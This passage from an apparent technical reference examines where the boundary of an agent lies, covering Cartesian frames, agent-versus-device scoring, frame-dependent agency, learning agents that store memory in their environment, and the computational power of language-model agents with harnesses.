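Abel and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. By their symmetry result, the thermostat passes this test exactly when the room does, so the test doesn't show which of them is the agent. The four rules in the table also involve no randomness, so the thermostat's plasticity is zero and it fails the test, even though it reacts to the temperature every time. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem puzzling, and suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's internal state instead of on its actions.

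### Cartesian frames

Exchanging the two sides keeps the line where it is. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, provide a way to move it. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts,

C = (A, E, ·),

where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and the function · gives a world a · e for every pair of options. A "world" is a possible outcome, described in as much detail as the modeller likes. The definition mentions neither observations nor time, but an option can be a whole policy and a world can be a whole history.

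Suppose that Ann and Ben are standing at opposite ends of a table, and each can lift or rest. With Ann as the agent, the rows are the agent's options and the columns are the environment's:

| | Ben lifts | Ben rests |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lifts | carried | tilted |
| Ann rests | tilted | still |

An agent can *ensure* a property if some row has that property in every column, and can *prevent* it if some row has it in no column. Ann can lift, which ensures that at least one end of the table leaves the floor, or rest, which prevents the table from being carried. An agent *controls* a property if it can both ensure and prevent it. Ann controls no property in this frame.

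The model doesn't show that Ann controls her end of the table, because "tilted" covers both the case where only her end is up and the case where only Ben's is. If the modeller separates these cases, Ann controls whether her end is up. What an agent controls therefore depends on the level of detail as well as on the boundary. Garrabrant and colleagues represent a change of detail as a function from detailed worlds to coarse ones, which here maps both kinds of tilt to "tilted".

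To bring Ben inside the boundary, let x be Ann's option, y Ben's option and z the option of everything else. A single function R(x, y, z) gives the resulting world. In Ann's frame, the agent chooses x and the environment chooses y and z. In the team's frame, the agent chooses x and y and the environment chooses only z. The function R is the same in both. Nothing besides Ann and Ben matters in this example, so z has only one possible value and the team's table has one column:

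| Team's option | Result |
|---|---|
| both lift | carried |
| only Ann lifts | tilted |
| only Ben lifts | tilted |
| both rest | still |

The team controls whether the table is carried, which neither member does alone. The two middle rows have the same result, so Garrabrant and colleagues count them as one option. They treat frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. Ann's frame alone does not determine the team's, because the column "Ben lifts" would look the same if the wind were lifting that end.

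Frames can also differ in how many options the agent has. A *morphism* from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, for which

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

A morphism from one frame to another matches each option of the first agent with an option of the second that has the same results. In one of the paper's examples, a driver values a seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and a highway at 5 in any weather. The driver then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. A morphism from the old frame to the new one matches each road and each kind of weather with itself. No morphism goes the other way, because nothing in the old frame is worth 6. The new road raises the value the driver can guarantee from 5 to 6.

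A driver who promises never to take the country road is an *additive subagent* of the same driver without the promise. Ann is a *multiplicative subagent* of Ann and Ben's team, because each of the team's options combines one of hers with one of Ben's. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation can be broken into these two steps. The larger agent first gives up some options, and the smaller agent is then a multiplicative subagent of the resulting agent.

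Promises also affect the people on the other side of the boundary. If Ann promises to lift, her table loses the row "Ann rests". Ben's table is Ann's turned on its side, so it loses a column. Ben's two options now lead to "carried" and "tilted", so he controls which outcome occurs, even though he has gained no new options.

The theory can also derive what an agent observes from the table. An agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches one of them when the property holds and the other when it does not. If Ann can see what Ben does before acting, Ann has two more options:

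| | Ben lifts | Ben rests |
|---|---|---|
| Ann copies Ben | carried | still |
| Ann does the opposite | tilted | tilted |

Ann now controls whether the table ends up level, because copying Ben ensures it and doing the opposite prevents it. But she cannot also observe whether it ends up level. If she could, one of her options would be to tilt the table if it ends up level and level it if it ends up tilted, which is a contradiction. In general, no agent can observe a property that it controls. Bringing Ben inside the boundary therefore changes his action from something Ann could observe into something the team chooses.

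Cartesian frames let a modeller compare boundaries exactly, but the modeller must first specify the agent's options. A thermostat with a fixed rule, like a Turing machine's control unit, has only one option, so its table has a single row and it controls nothing. If the modeller counts the other rules that designers could have installed, the table has many rows. Physics does not determine which alternatives to count. Garrabrant and colleagues also left probabilities for later work, so their framework cannot yet describe an agent as maximizing expected utility.

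### A boundary that holds at a distance

According to another account, a boundary exists only because of the level of detail at which a system is described. This account treats the boundary as an abstraction, a simplified description that holds when the system is described in broad terms and fails when it is described in fine detail.

A detailed model of two distant stars, for example, would follow the hot gas inside each one, but almost none of that motion affects the other star. Once an astronomer knows each star's total mass, momentum and position, the remaining details of one reveal almost nothing about the other.

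On this account, the same relationship holds between an agent and the distant parts of its environment. Most detail is lost in the air, wires and walls between a thermostat and the far side of a house. Nobody upstairs can detect the voltage in one of the thermostat's transistors, and the thermostat cannot detect the position of one air molecule upstairs. Whether the heater is on still matters at a distance, and this is the thermostat's action. The approximate temperature of the house still matters to the thermostat, and this is its observation.

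The low-level model has no such boundary. Heat passes through the thermostat's case, current passes through its wires, and matter on each side affects matter on the other. The abstraction leaks if these details have effects that the high-level model leaves out. For example, a thermostat's own electronics can warm its sensor, so the reading depends partly on the processor's workload. Someone who opens the case to use a voltmeter, or who crushes the device, is no longer interacting with it at a distance and needs the low-level model.

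On this account, an observation is a summary of the environment, and noise can make the data that reach the agent differ from that summary. Unusually, an agent can therefore be mistaken about its own observations, whereas the definitions at the start of this reference assume that every observation arrives intact.

The account also explains why the position of a boundary often makes little difference. The eye and the optic nerve carry nearly the same information about a distant tree, so drawing the boundary at either gives nearly the same high-level model. The modeller has less freedom on the action side, because the actions are part of that model, though a driver might still count the car as part of the agent. However, the boundary's position did matter in the example based on Jiang's work, because shrinking the picture removed the lamp.

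The modeller still has to choose what counts as far away, because the summary depends on it. The far side of the room is far enough for an occupant, while the next component on the circuit board may be far enough for an engineer tracing a fault.

### Scoring agents against devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between two ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between similar alternatives into a calculation. A *device* description says directly which output follows which input. An *agent* description names a goal and derives the outputs from it. If an observer considers the two kinds equally likely beforehand, then

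P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the average probability that agent descriptions assign to the observed outputs, weighted by the descriptions' priors. M_d is the same average for device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 281 trillion, possible rules. An agent tries to reach a particular balloon, so there are four possible goals. Both kinds of description allow occasional departures from the rule or the best move.

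In one run, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of the probability, for which lower is better, is 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices. This gives

P(agent | behaviour) = e^(−11.31) / (e^(−11.31) + e^(−18.16)) ≈ 0.999.

In another run, the triangle goes round in circles for 25 steps. The figures are then 37.48 for agents and 18.01 for devices, which favours a device by more than a hundred million to one. But the calculation strongly favours an agent even when the triangle reaches the blue balloon inefficiently, taking 66 steps instead of the minimum of 36, because the balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule.

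The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. Describing the triangle as a device scores 64.49, where lower is better. Describing it as an agent scores 92.14 if the agent must keep a single goal and 30.30 if it can change goals. From the same movements, an observer who considers only fixed goals should therefore conclude that the triangle is a device, while one who allows for changes of goal should conclude that it is an agent.

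The result for a run in which the triangle follows the walls has a similar weakness. The calculation strongly favours classifying the triangle as a device, but none of the four available goals involved walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case. It only reacts to the position on the board, but the description "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its numerical weights.

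The method assumes that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. It helps determine whether the system inside a boundary is an agent, but not where to draw the boundary.

### Four conditions and a thermostat

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues make a more general claim: any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They start from the definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, proposed, and divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A reference frame contains a commitment about how to judge each condition. The thermostat can pass or fail every one of them:

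| Condition | Frame in which it passes | Frame in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | the individual is whatever is inside the case | the individual is the whole heating system |
| Source of action | the variables include the thermostat's setting | the only variables are temperature and switch |
| Goal | any goal that fits the behaviour counts | a goal counts only if it is simpler than a mechanical rule |
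| Adaptation | any change of output with input counts | only a change in the rule itself counts |

The boundary condition differs from the others because choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about. We should expect a thermostat and a heating system to have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

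To illustrate the source of action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls because of a wrecking ball and its operator. In a model with only two variables, the temperature pushes the thermostat's switch in much the same way as the ball pushes the wall. If the setting is also a variable, the same temperature can turn the heater on under one setting and off under another, so part of the cause is inside the thermostat. The choice of variables changes the answer, as Kenton and colleagues also found, but the three-variable model is better because it explains the setting's effect, which the other model leaves out.

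The argument about goals is stronger. A thermostat stuck at "on" fits the goal of keeping the heater on, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which goals are meaningful, and has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, so a slight change in that principle could change whether it counts as an agent.

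Whether a system counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour the observer treats as meaningful. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem from their earlier work to this effect. An ordinary thermostat responds to temperature but always follows the same rule. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up changes its rule, and so meets the stricter standard in the table. But its learning procedure may itself be fixed, and an observer could require that to change too.

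They acknowledge that their case is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof of the main claim to future work.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the commitments that make up a frame as "arbitrary". This is a much stronger claim than saying that agency is relative, and the thermostat example does not support it. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat. Speed is relative, but only the first figure helps the passenger work out when the train will arrive. Physics also has exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Frames for agency have no complete set of such rules, although Garrabrant and colleagues provide some for moving options across a boundary.

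Barandiaran and colleagues give a reason to think some boundaries are not the observer's choice. Their first condition for agency is that a system "must define its own individuality", and they think even very simple cell-like systems can meet their conditions. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane and dies if the membrane fails, whereas a thermostat does nothing to maintain its factory-made case. An observer who drew the bacterium's boundary elsewhere would miss a fact about how it stays alive.

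This argument works well for cells, but it does not settle every case. A spider builds and repairs its web, yet most people would not count the web as part of the spider, though someone studying how spiders detect prey might. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also looks for agency in the system itself. It argues that interpretations based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and that explaining how an agent initiates its own actions is more promising.

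Even when observers can choose between frames, they have ways to rank them. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for selecting frames by their predictive or explanatory power. An observer who takes the thermostat's goal to be a temperature of 20 degrees can predict that the heater will run for longer if someone opens a window in winter. Taking a rock's goal to be convincing everyone that it is a rock, another of Abel and colleagues' examples, yields no new predictions.

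*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing for consistency instead of comparing predictions. The modeller specifies a partially observable Markov decision process, including a goal, and interprets the system's internal states as beliefs about whatever the system cannot observe. The interpretation is acceptable only if those beliefs fit how the system actually changes and its actions are the best given the beliefs and the goal. This test can rule out a frame, but it does not rank the frames that pass. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a related framework that can also represent some kinds of limited reasoning, so a system can count as having something like beliefs and desires without reasoning perfectly.

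Modellers can also compare boundaries by their leakage, which Critch's measures quantify. Few important signals cross a line drawn around the thermostat's case, but many cross a line through the middle of its circuit board. A model that listed only temperature and "on" or "off" as the interface at that second line would omit most of them.

These criteria can favour different frames for different purposes. An engineer repairing the thermostat needs to treat it as a circuit, with the sensor as part of its surroundings. Someone estimating the heating bill can ignore the circuit and treat the thermostat and heater together as an agent that keeps the house at 20 degrees. But some frames are worse for both purposes, such as one that treats half the circuit board and a curtain as the agent.

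## Learning agents that keep memory in the environment

Redrawing the line between a thermostat and its room changes only the description. In a system that learns, the way memory is attached can also affect what the system learns, because training depends on identifying which earlier notes led to a later success. Turing's P-type machine, which used its tape through visible actions, already had this problem. Arranging the surroundings so that an agent has little to remember can reduce the problem.

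### A cook with no memory

In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described in terms of the customary ways of using it. In a hospital, for example, nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile. By convention, one wrapped in paper is clean and one in the bin is dirty, so the staff don't have to remember where each has been.

Their program Toast simulates a short-order cook. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and then cleaned up. At each step the program does the following:

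1. It picks an ingredient that it is already preparing.
2. It looks up the one action that takes this ingredient to its next state.
3. If the action needs a tool, it picks one. It performs the action if the tool is clean, and otherwise cleans the tool.

An egg for scrambling is first fresh, then broken, then beaten, then cooked. The program Toast can tell from the egg's condition what to do next, so it stores no plan and no model of the kitchen.

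With several eggs in the kitchen, the cook also has to return to the one it was working on. If it picked any unfinished egg each time, it might keep starting new eggs and never finish one. Agre and Horswill prove that a cook with no internal memory can avoid this by always taking the leftmost unfinished egg. That egg remains the leftmost unfinished one until it is done, because finished eggs never become unfinished. Actual versions of Toast used other conventions, such as treating an egg as part of an order if it was no longer whole, or if it was in the work area rather than the refrigerator.

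The eggs count as part of the cook under the memory test, because they carry the only record of its work, but not under the integrity test, because anyone in the kitchen can change that record. If somebody else cracks an egg, Toast will treat it as part of an order, so the program can usefully carry on from wherever other people leave things. Agre and Horswill find it hard to draw a clear line around an agent's cognition, because the chain of causes behind an act such as pouring milk runs back and forth between the agent and its surroundings.

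Toast does not learn; its programmers supplied both the table of actions and the conventions. A learning agent has to discover what to record and how to use the record.

### One bit for a cart

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, tested whether a program could learn by trial and error to keep memory in its environment. In one task, a cart must travel from an unloading point to a loading point and back, earning a reward when it returns. It cannot see whether it is loaded, so a place in the middle of the track looks the same in both directions. No fixed rule based only on the current view can pick the right direction on both trips.

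One bit of external memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and moves right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit, then moves left while the bit is clear. Setting and clearing the bit are actions, and the bit's value is part of each observation. Peshkin and colleagues compare this to leaving a book by the door to remember to take it to work.

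The designer can add such a memory in two ways. One is to add separate actions for changing bits, so that every change takes a step. The other is to combine each ordinary action with each possible setting of the memory, so that the cart moves and writes at once. This multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ for L bits, so a cart with two moves and three bits would have 16 actions. The experiments used one bit and separate actions.

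Peshkin and colleagues compared the learning methods SARSA and VAPS over 50 runs of 1,000 trips each. On a track with five locations, both usually found the shortest trip. The researchers then added a second loading point, where picking up a load led to a punishment. VAPS still came close to the best policy every time, but SARSA did not. After a bad trip, VAPS makes larger changes for unlikely choices, which are more often the mistakes. SARSA lowers its estimate of every choice along the way equally, a weakness it shares with Turing's pain signal.

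This design has two boundaries. The outer one encloses what Peshkin and colleagues describe as the whole agent, a learner together with its memory bits, while the inner one excludes the bits, which the learner treats as part of its environment. All four tests favour the outer boundary, for the same reasons that they put a persistent Turing machine's work tape inside the machine. The inner boundary is still useful because it allows a learning method designed for ordinary environments to be applied to the memory without any special provision for it.

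### Why a freely writable memory is hard to use

In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) explain why the approach did not scale well to harder tasks. In their general version, the agent observes a pair (o, m), where o comes from the original environment and m is the state of the memory. It chooses a pair (a, w), where a is an ordinary action and w is an instruction to the memory.

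In one of their tasks, an agent has to reach a cookie while a force pulls it downwards. It can turn the force off by pressing a button, but it can't see whether the force is on. A single bit of memory could record this, but the agent can write "off" without pressing the button. Since "off" has often been followed by a cookie, the agent then expects a reward that it is unlikely to get. The effect resembles the delusion box, although here it comes from a mistake in learning.

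Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore replaced the free bits with a small buffer. The agent decides when to save an observation to the buffer but can't store anything else there. In hallway tasks, agents with a buffer that held up to six observations learned to reach the goal. Agents with an LSTM, a standard neural network that stores information about past inputs in its internal state, did no better than chance. By the influence test, the buffer is less fully part of the agent than a free bit is, but agents learned to use it more reliably.

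An accurate but incomplete memory can mislead a learning agent. Suppose an agent must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn 1 point, every situation looks the same, and the memory holds only the last action saved. Rewards lose a tenth of their value for each step of delay. Once the agent has learned the correct sequence, starting with action 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But if it starts with action 2, its memory reads "2", just as it does after actions 1 and 2, when action 3 would earn the point. A learning method that bases an action's value on the observation that follows it will therefore value starting with action 2 at 0.9. The agent will switch to starting with action 2 and earn nothing. Larger memories, and methods that look further ahead when valuing an action, reduce the problem.

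### Training through the memory

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, avoided much of this trial and error by making the memory part of what training adjusts. Their machine has a neural network as its controller and a table of numbers as its memory, with each row of the table serving as one location. A Turing machine's head is always on exactly one square. The head of a neural Turing machine spreads its attention over all the rows, giving row i a weight w(i), and the weights add up to 1. If M(i) is the content of row i, the head reads

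r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i).

To write, it partly erases each row and then adds something new:

new M(i) = M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a,

where the controller chooses e, how much to erase, and a, what to add.

Suppose three rows hold the numbers 0, 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The head reads 0.8, whereas a Turing machine's head on the middle square would read 1. The blurring makes small changes in the reading possible. Moving 0.01 of the weight from the first row to the middle one would raise the reading by 0.01, and raising the content of the middle row by 0.1 would raise it by 0.08. If the machine's final answer is wrong, training can use such figures to calculate how the controller should have written or read differently many steps earlier, without trying the alternatives.

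The controller can find a row by content, looking for one similar to a pattern it supplies, or by position, shifting its attention from the row it used last. In one experiment, the machine learned to copy sequences of up to 20 random eight-digit binary patterns. It then copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. On a sequence of 120, it repeated one pattern, which put everything after it one place out. An LSTM trained on the same task deteriorated rapidly beyond length 20, although it had about 1.35 million parameters and the simplest version of the neural Turing machine had only 17,162. Adding rows to the memory doesn't increase the number of parameters, just as a longer tape doesn't add rules to a Turing machine's table.

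In that version, the controller has no internal state. On a task of recalling the next item in a list, it learned faster than a controller with an internal LSTM. It could probably do without internal memory for the same reason Toast could, which is that whatever it needed was somewhere it could look.

The memory that Graves and colleagues call "external" is external only to the controller. In their diagram, a dashed line encloses both and separates them from the outside world. This is the same outer boundary as in the cart's case, and the tests support it for the same reasons. The two systems differ in how training treats the inner boundary, between the controller and the memory. Peshkin and colleagues' learner can find out what a bit does only by using it, while Graves and colleagues' training procedure uses the memory's equations.

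Those equations require more computation as the memory grows, because the head touches every row, as Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*. The method also requires calculating the effect of small changes through the memory, which can't be done with a search engine or with the files and notes that language-model agents use. Zaremba and Sutskever tried a compromise in which the machine learns where to move its heads by trial and reward, but learns what to write by this kind of calculation.

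| System | Learning where to read and write | Learning what to write | What training must know about the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peshkin and colleagues | trial and reward | trial and reward | nothing |
| Zaremba and Sutskever | trial and reward | calculation | how its contents affect the output |
| Graves and colleagues | calculation | calculation | how its contents and the head's position affect the output |

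The machine was difficult to train. It learned to reverse a sequence only when the researchers started with short examples, gradually lengthened them, and used a special controller that could copy symbols directly. When they tried to teach it to sort, it relied heavily on the controller's own memory instead of the external memory. Turing's exchange between internal states and symbols on the tape therefore also occurs in learning systems, and the designer doesn't fully control which of the two the system will use. Researchers are still revising the neural Turing machine, and *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) keeps its division into a controller and a memory matrix.

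### Artifacts

The agents described so far have a memory that somebody built for them. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, ask whether ordinary features of an environment can do the same job for an agent that has no special actions for writing and no reward for remembering. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees an earlier one. In symbols, o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if

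P(Oₜ′ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1 for some earlier time t′.

In their example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. She may see a folded page, an unfolded page or something unrelated. Whenever she sees the folded page, she knows she saw it unfolded earlier.

The *artifact reduction theorem* states that a history containing an artifact, along with the observation it guarantees, has an entry to spare. Let H be the full history and H′ the same history without the guaranteed observation. Then

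I(Oₜ₊₁ ; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁ ; H′),

so the shorter history is just as informative about what comes next. Suppose that Alice's history consists of an unfolded page, two unrelated sights and a folded page. The information in H equals the information in H′ plus whatever the unfolded page adds for someone who already knows H′. But H′ still contains the folded page, which guarantees the unfolded one, so the addition is zero. With k artifacts that guarantee k different observations, the history can lose k entries.

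The theorem is correct, but it concerns only how many observations an ideal predictor would have to keep, not how large a learning program must be. It also holds whether or not the agent made the artifact.

Martin and colleagues propose a test for externalised memory that connects artifacts with the size of an agent. A learner passes if it does at least as well with an artifact as a larger learner of the same design does without one. The difference in size is an upper limit on how much memory the learner has externalised.

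### Three experiments on a grid

In the experiments, a learner has to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white dots, and the full view shows the learner's cell and the eight around it. Walls are invisible. The learner's only reward is 1 point each time it reaches the goal, after which it returns to the start.

Some of the learners use linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the visible pixels. They have 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action, one for each visible pixel, so learners with fewer weights also receive a smaller part of the picture. The others are deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks with two or three layers and 4 to 32 units in each hidden layer, which always receive the whole picture. Martin and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and used a 5% significance level.

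In the first experiment, a line on the floor marks the shortest path to the goal. In the second, the grid contains one of four other fixed features: a path eight steps longer than necessary, a path that heads for the goal and then veers away, a random path, or landmarks such as triangles and circles. In the third, the learner leaves its own trail, which gradually fades. These are the average totals for the linear learners:

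| What the learner can see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Slightly longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
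| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The first experiment gives the clearest result. A learner with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path reached the goal 6,467 times, while one with 64 weights and no path reached it 1,921 times. By the proposed measure, the small learner had externalised up to 48 weights per action. The small learner sees only the middle of its own cell, but a few pixels there show which way the path runs.

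In the second experiment, all four features passed the test with linear learners, and all except the misleading path passed with DQNs. In the third experiment, the learner's own trail passed in one comparison, where a learner with 256 weights and a trail scored 7,599 and a learner with 400 weights and no trail scored 6,434. There are no DQN results for the trail, because DQNs could not learn a good policy in an environment that kept changing.

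### Guidance or memory?

A line drawn by the experimenters looks the same on the learner's first visit as on its hundredth, so it contains no record of what the learner did. It can still make up for the learner's limited knowledge, as a road sign helps a driver who doesn't know the roads well. The test measures how much an environment reduces the size of learner needed, but it can't distinguish a record of the past from a useful hint.

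The formal definition doesn't solve this problem. Every trip begins at the same cell, so a view of any other recognizable cell guarantees that the learner saw the starting cell earlier. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts nearly every view on the blank grid as an artifact, even though that grid is supposed to be the condition without artifacts.

The second experiment rules out the idea that learners simply follow paths, as Martin and colleagues argue, but it also counts against calling the effect memory, because the landmarks passed the test and a triangle on the floor does not record where anyone has been. With 576 weights, the misleading path did as well as the shortest one. The most likely explanation is that any distinctive marks make the cells easier to tell apart.

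The third experiment comes closest to separating memory from guidance, because it is the only one in which the marks depend on what the learner has done, but its evidence is weak. The trail passed partly because the score without a path happened to fall from 6,842 at 256 weights to 6,434 at 400. If both learners have 256 weights, the trail's advantage is 757, only about 1.4 times its standard error. The learner with landmarks scored 7,657 at that size, slightly more than the learner with the trail, so the trail may have helped only by making the cells look different.

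Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can read the fixed paths but not write them, and suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing when learning to navigate. The results support their practical conclusion that a better environment can sometimes replace a larger agent. But for a learner that can see enough of the picture, the best move on this grid depends only on its present position, so it doesn't need to remember how it got there.

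A stricter experiment could give each learner a fading trail copied from another learner's run, with the same number of marks. If learners did better with their own trails than with copied ones, the difference would be due to the record of their own past. The 1999 cart already provides a test of this kind. A mark fixed in advance would not help it, because at the same place on the track it must move right on the way out and left on the way back.

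## Where a language-model agent ends

The AI agents that write software and search the web in 2026 also keep much of their memory outside the part that chooses actions. That part is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the agent works. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its files.

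Suppose a user asks such an agent to add up the figures in a file. One step of its work goes as follows:

1. The harness assembles the input, which consists of general instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and a record of anything done so far. All of it has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once.
2. The model generates text one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next. In this case the text is a request to open the file.
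3. The harness recognizes the request as a tool call, opens the file and adds its contents, "47, 86, 95", to the record.

In the next step the figures are part of the input, and the model generates "228". This text contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) describes a program that runs Turing machines on language models. The program normally continues a run by sending the model the entire exchange so far, but it can be set to send only the instructions and the simulated machine's current configuration. The model is then in the position of Turing's imagined worker, who forgets everything between sittings and relies on a note.

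Computers that run language models keep a cache of intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) treats this cache as the model's state. The cache saves time, but the computer could rebuild it from the text, so it adds no information to the text.

### Running a Turing machine on a language model

A language model with a window of fixed size is, by itself, no more powerful than a finite automaton. The window can hold only finitely many texts, and if the system always picks the most probable token, each text leads to exactly one next text. A toy model with two tokens and a window of ten has 1,024 possible full windows, the same as the number of ways to fill the ten-square tape described earlier. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves the equivalence in general.

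An external memory removes this limit. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B as the processor of a simple computer. The computer's memory is a dictionary that matches names to values and can grow without limit. One entry holds the next prompt, another the position of the simulated head, and numbered entries the squares of the simulated tape.

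The simulated machine is universal and has 15 states and two symbols. One of its rules is that when it reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B. Suppose the machine is in state A and its head is at square 42, which holds a 0. The harness fetches the prompt for state A, inserts the symbol from square 42 and sends the result to the model. The model returns a line of text that assigns the prompt for state B to the "next step" entry, assigns 0 to square 42 and adds 1 to the head's position. The harness makes these changes and begins again.

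Schuurmans limited the harness almost entirely to pattern matching that a finite automaton could do, so that the harness would not be the source of the universality. One of the 15 states does the same thing whichever symbol it scans, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model with random sampling turned off, and every reply was correct. Since the same prompt always gets the same reply, those 29 checks cover a computation of any length. However, other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if … then … else".

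In this system, the simulated machine's rules, current state and tape are all in the dictionary. The weights only determine which of two short lines the model prints. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the model and harness together are the machine, and the prompts are the program.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, objected that the pattern matching in the 2023 system still did some of the model's work. Their system replaces the dictionary with one long string of symbols. At each step, the model reads the first two symbols and generates a replacement for the first. The replacement goes to the end of the string and the old first symbol drops out, so the string works as a queue. Each symbol is a compound, much like Shannon's, that can record a tape symbol, the simulated machine's internal state and a marker for moving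 the head.

For example, let a star show where the head is. These are the steps that move it from c to b:

- a b c* d
- b c* d a
- c* d a b*
- d a b* c

A symbol that moves to the end gets a star if and only if its right-hand neighbour has one. This rule can only move stars left, so to move the head right, the system sends several markers round the string many times. In a string of 100 symbols, simulating one step to the left takes 200 operations and one to the right takes 980,400. The complete system has 2,027 rules, and Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied all of them correctly with a single set of instructions.

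Schuurmans and colleagues call the model in this system "unaided", which is only partly true. Something other than the model has to store the part of the string outside the window, move the window along, and put each new symbol at the far end instead of directly after the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call this component the context manager, and it is part of the harness. They show that the same kind of fixed model can be weak or universal depending on which one it has:

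| What the context manager does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary of fixed length | no more than a finite automaton can |
| Moves the window along and adds one symbol per step | anything a Turing machine can compute in space proportional to the input |
| Does the same, but can add two symbols in a step | anything a Turing machine can compute |
| Gives the model an unlimited memory to read and write | anything a Turing machine can compute |

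A system of the first kind cannot check binary sums of arbitrary length when the three numbers arrive one after another. The three-state automaton described earlier could check them only because it read them column by column. Viriyasuthee adds intermediate cases, such as an agent that divides tasks into a limited number of subtasks and cannot look up finished ones later. This agent has the power of an automaton with a stack, which is more powerful than a finite automaton and less powerful than a Turing machine.

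Cui and colleagues also point out that if the harness can run any Python program, the whole system is universal regardless of the model. Even a machine with two internal states can be universal, and universality doesn't make a system good at tasks such as fixing software. The proofs therefore show what kind of memory a system needs, but little about how capable it is.

### Where the comparison fails

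*Neural Paging* (2026) compares the parts of such a system to those of a Turing machine. The model corresponds to the finite control, the context window to the section of tape under the head, and external memory to the whole tape. The comparison is useful but approximate, because the model's fixed weights correspond only to the control's table of rules and not to its internal state, which changes at every step. That state must be stored in the text, as it was in Schuurmans's dictionary, so anyone who equates the model with the control must count some of the text as part of the control too.

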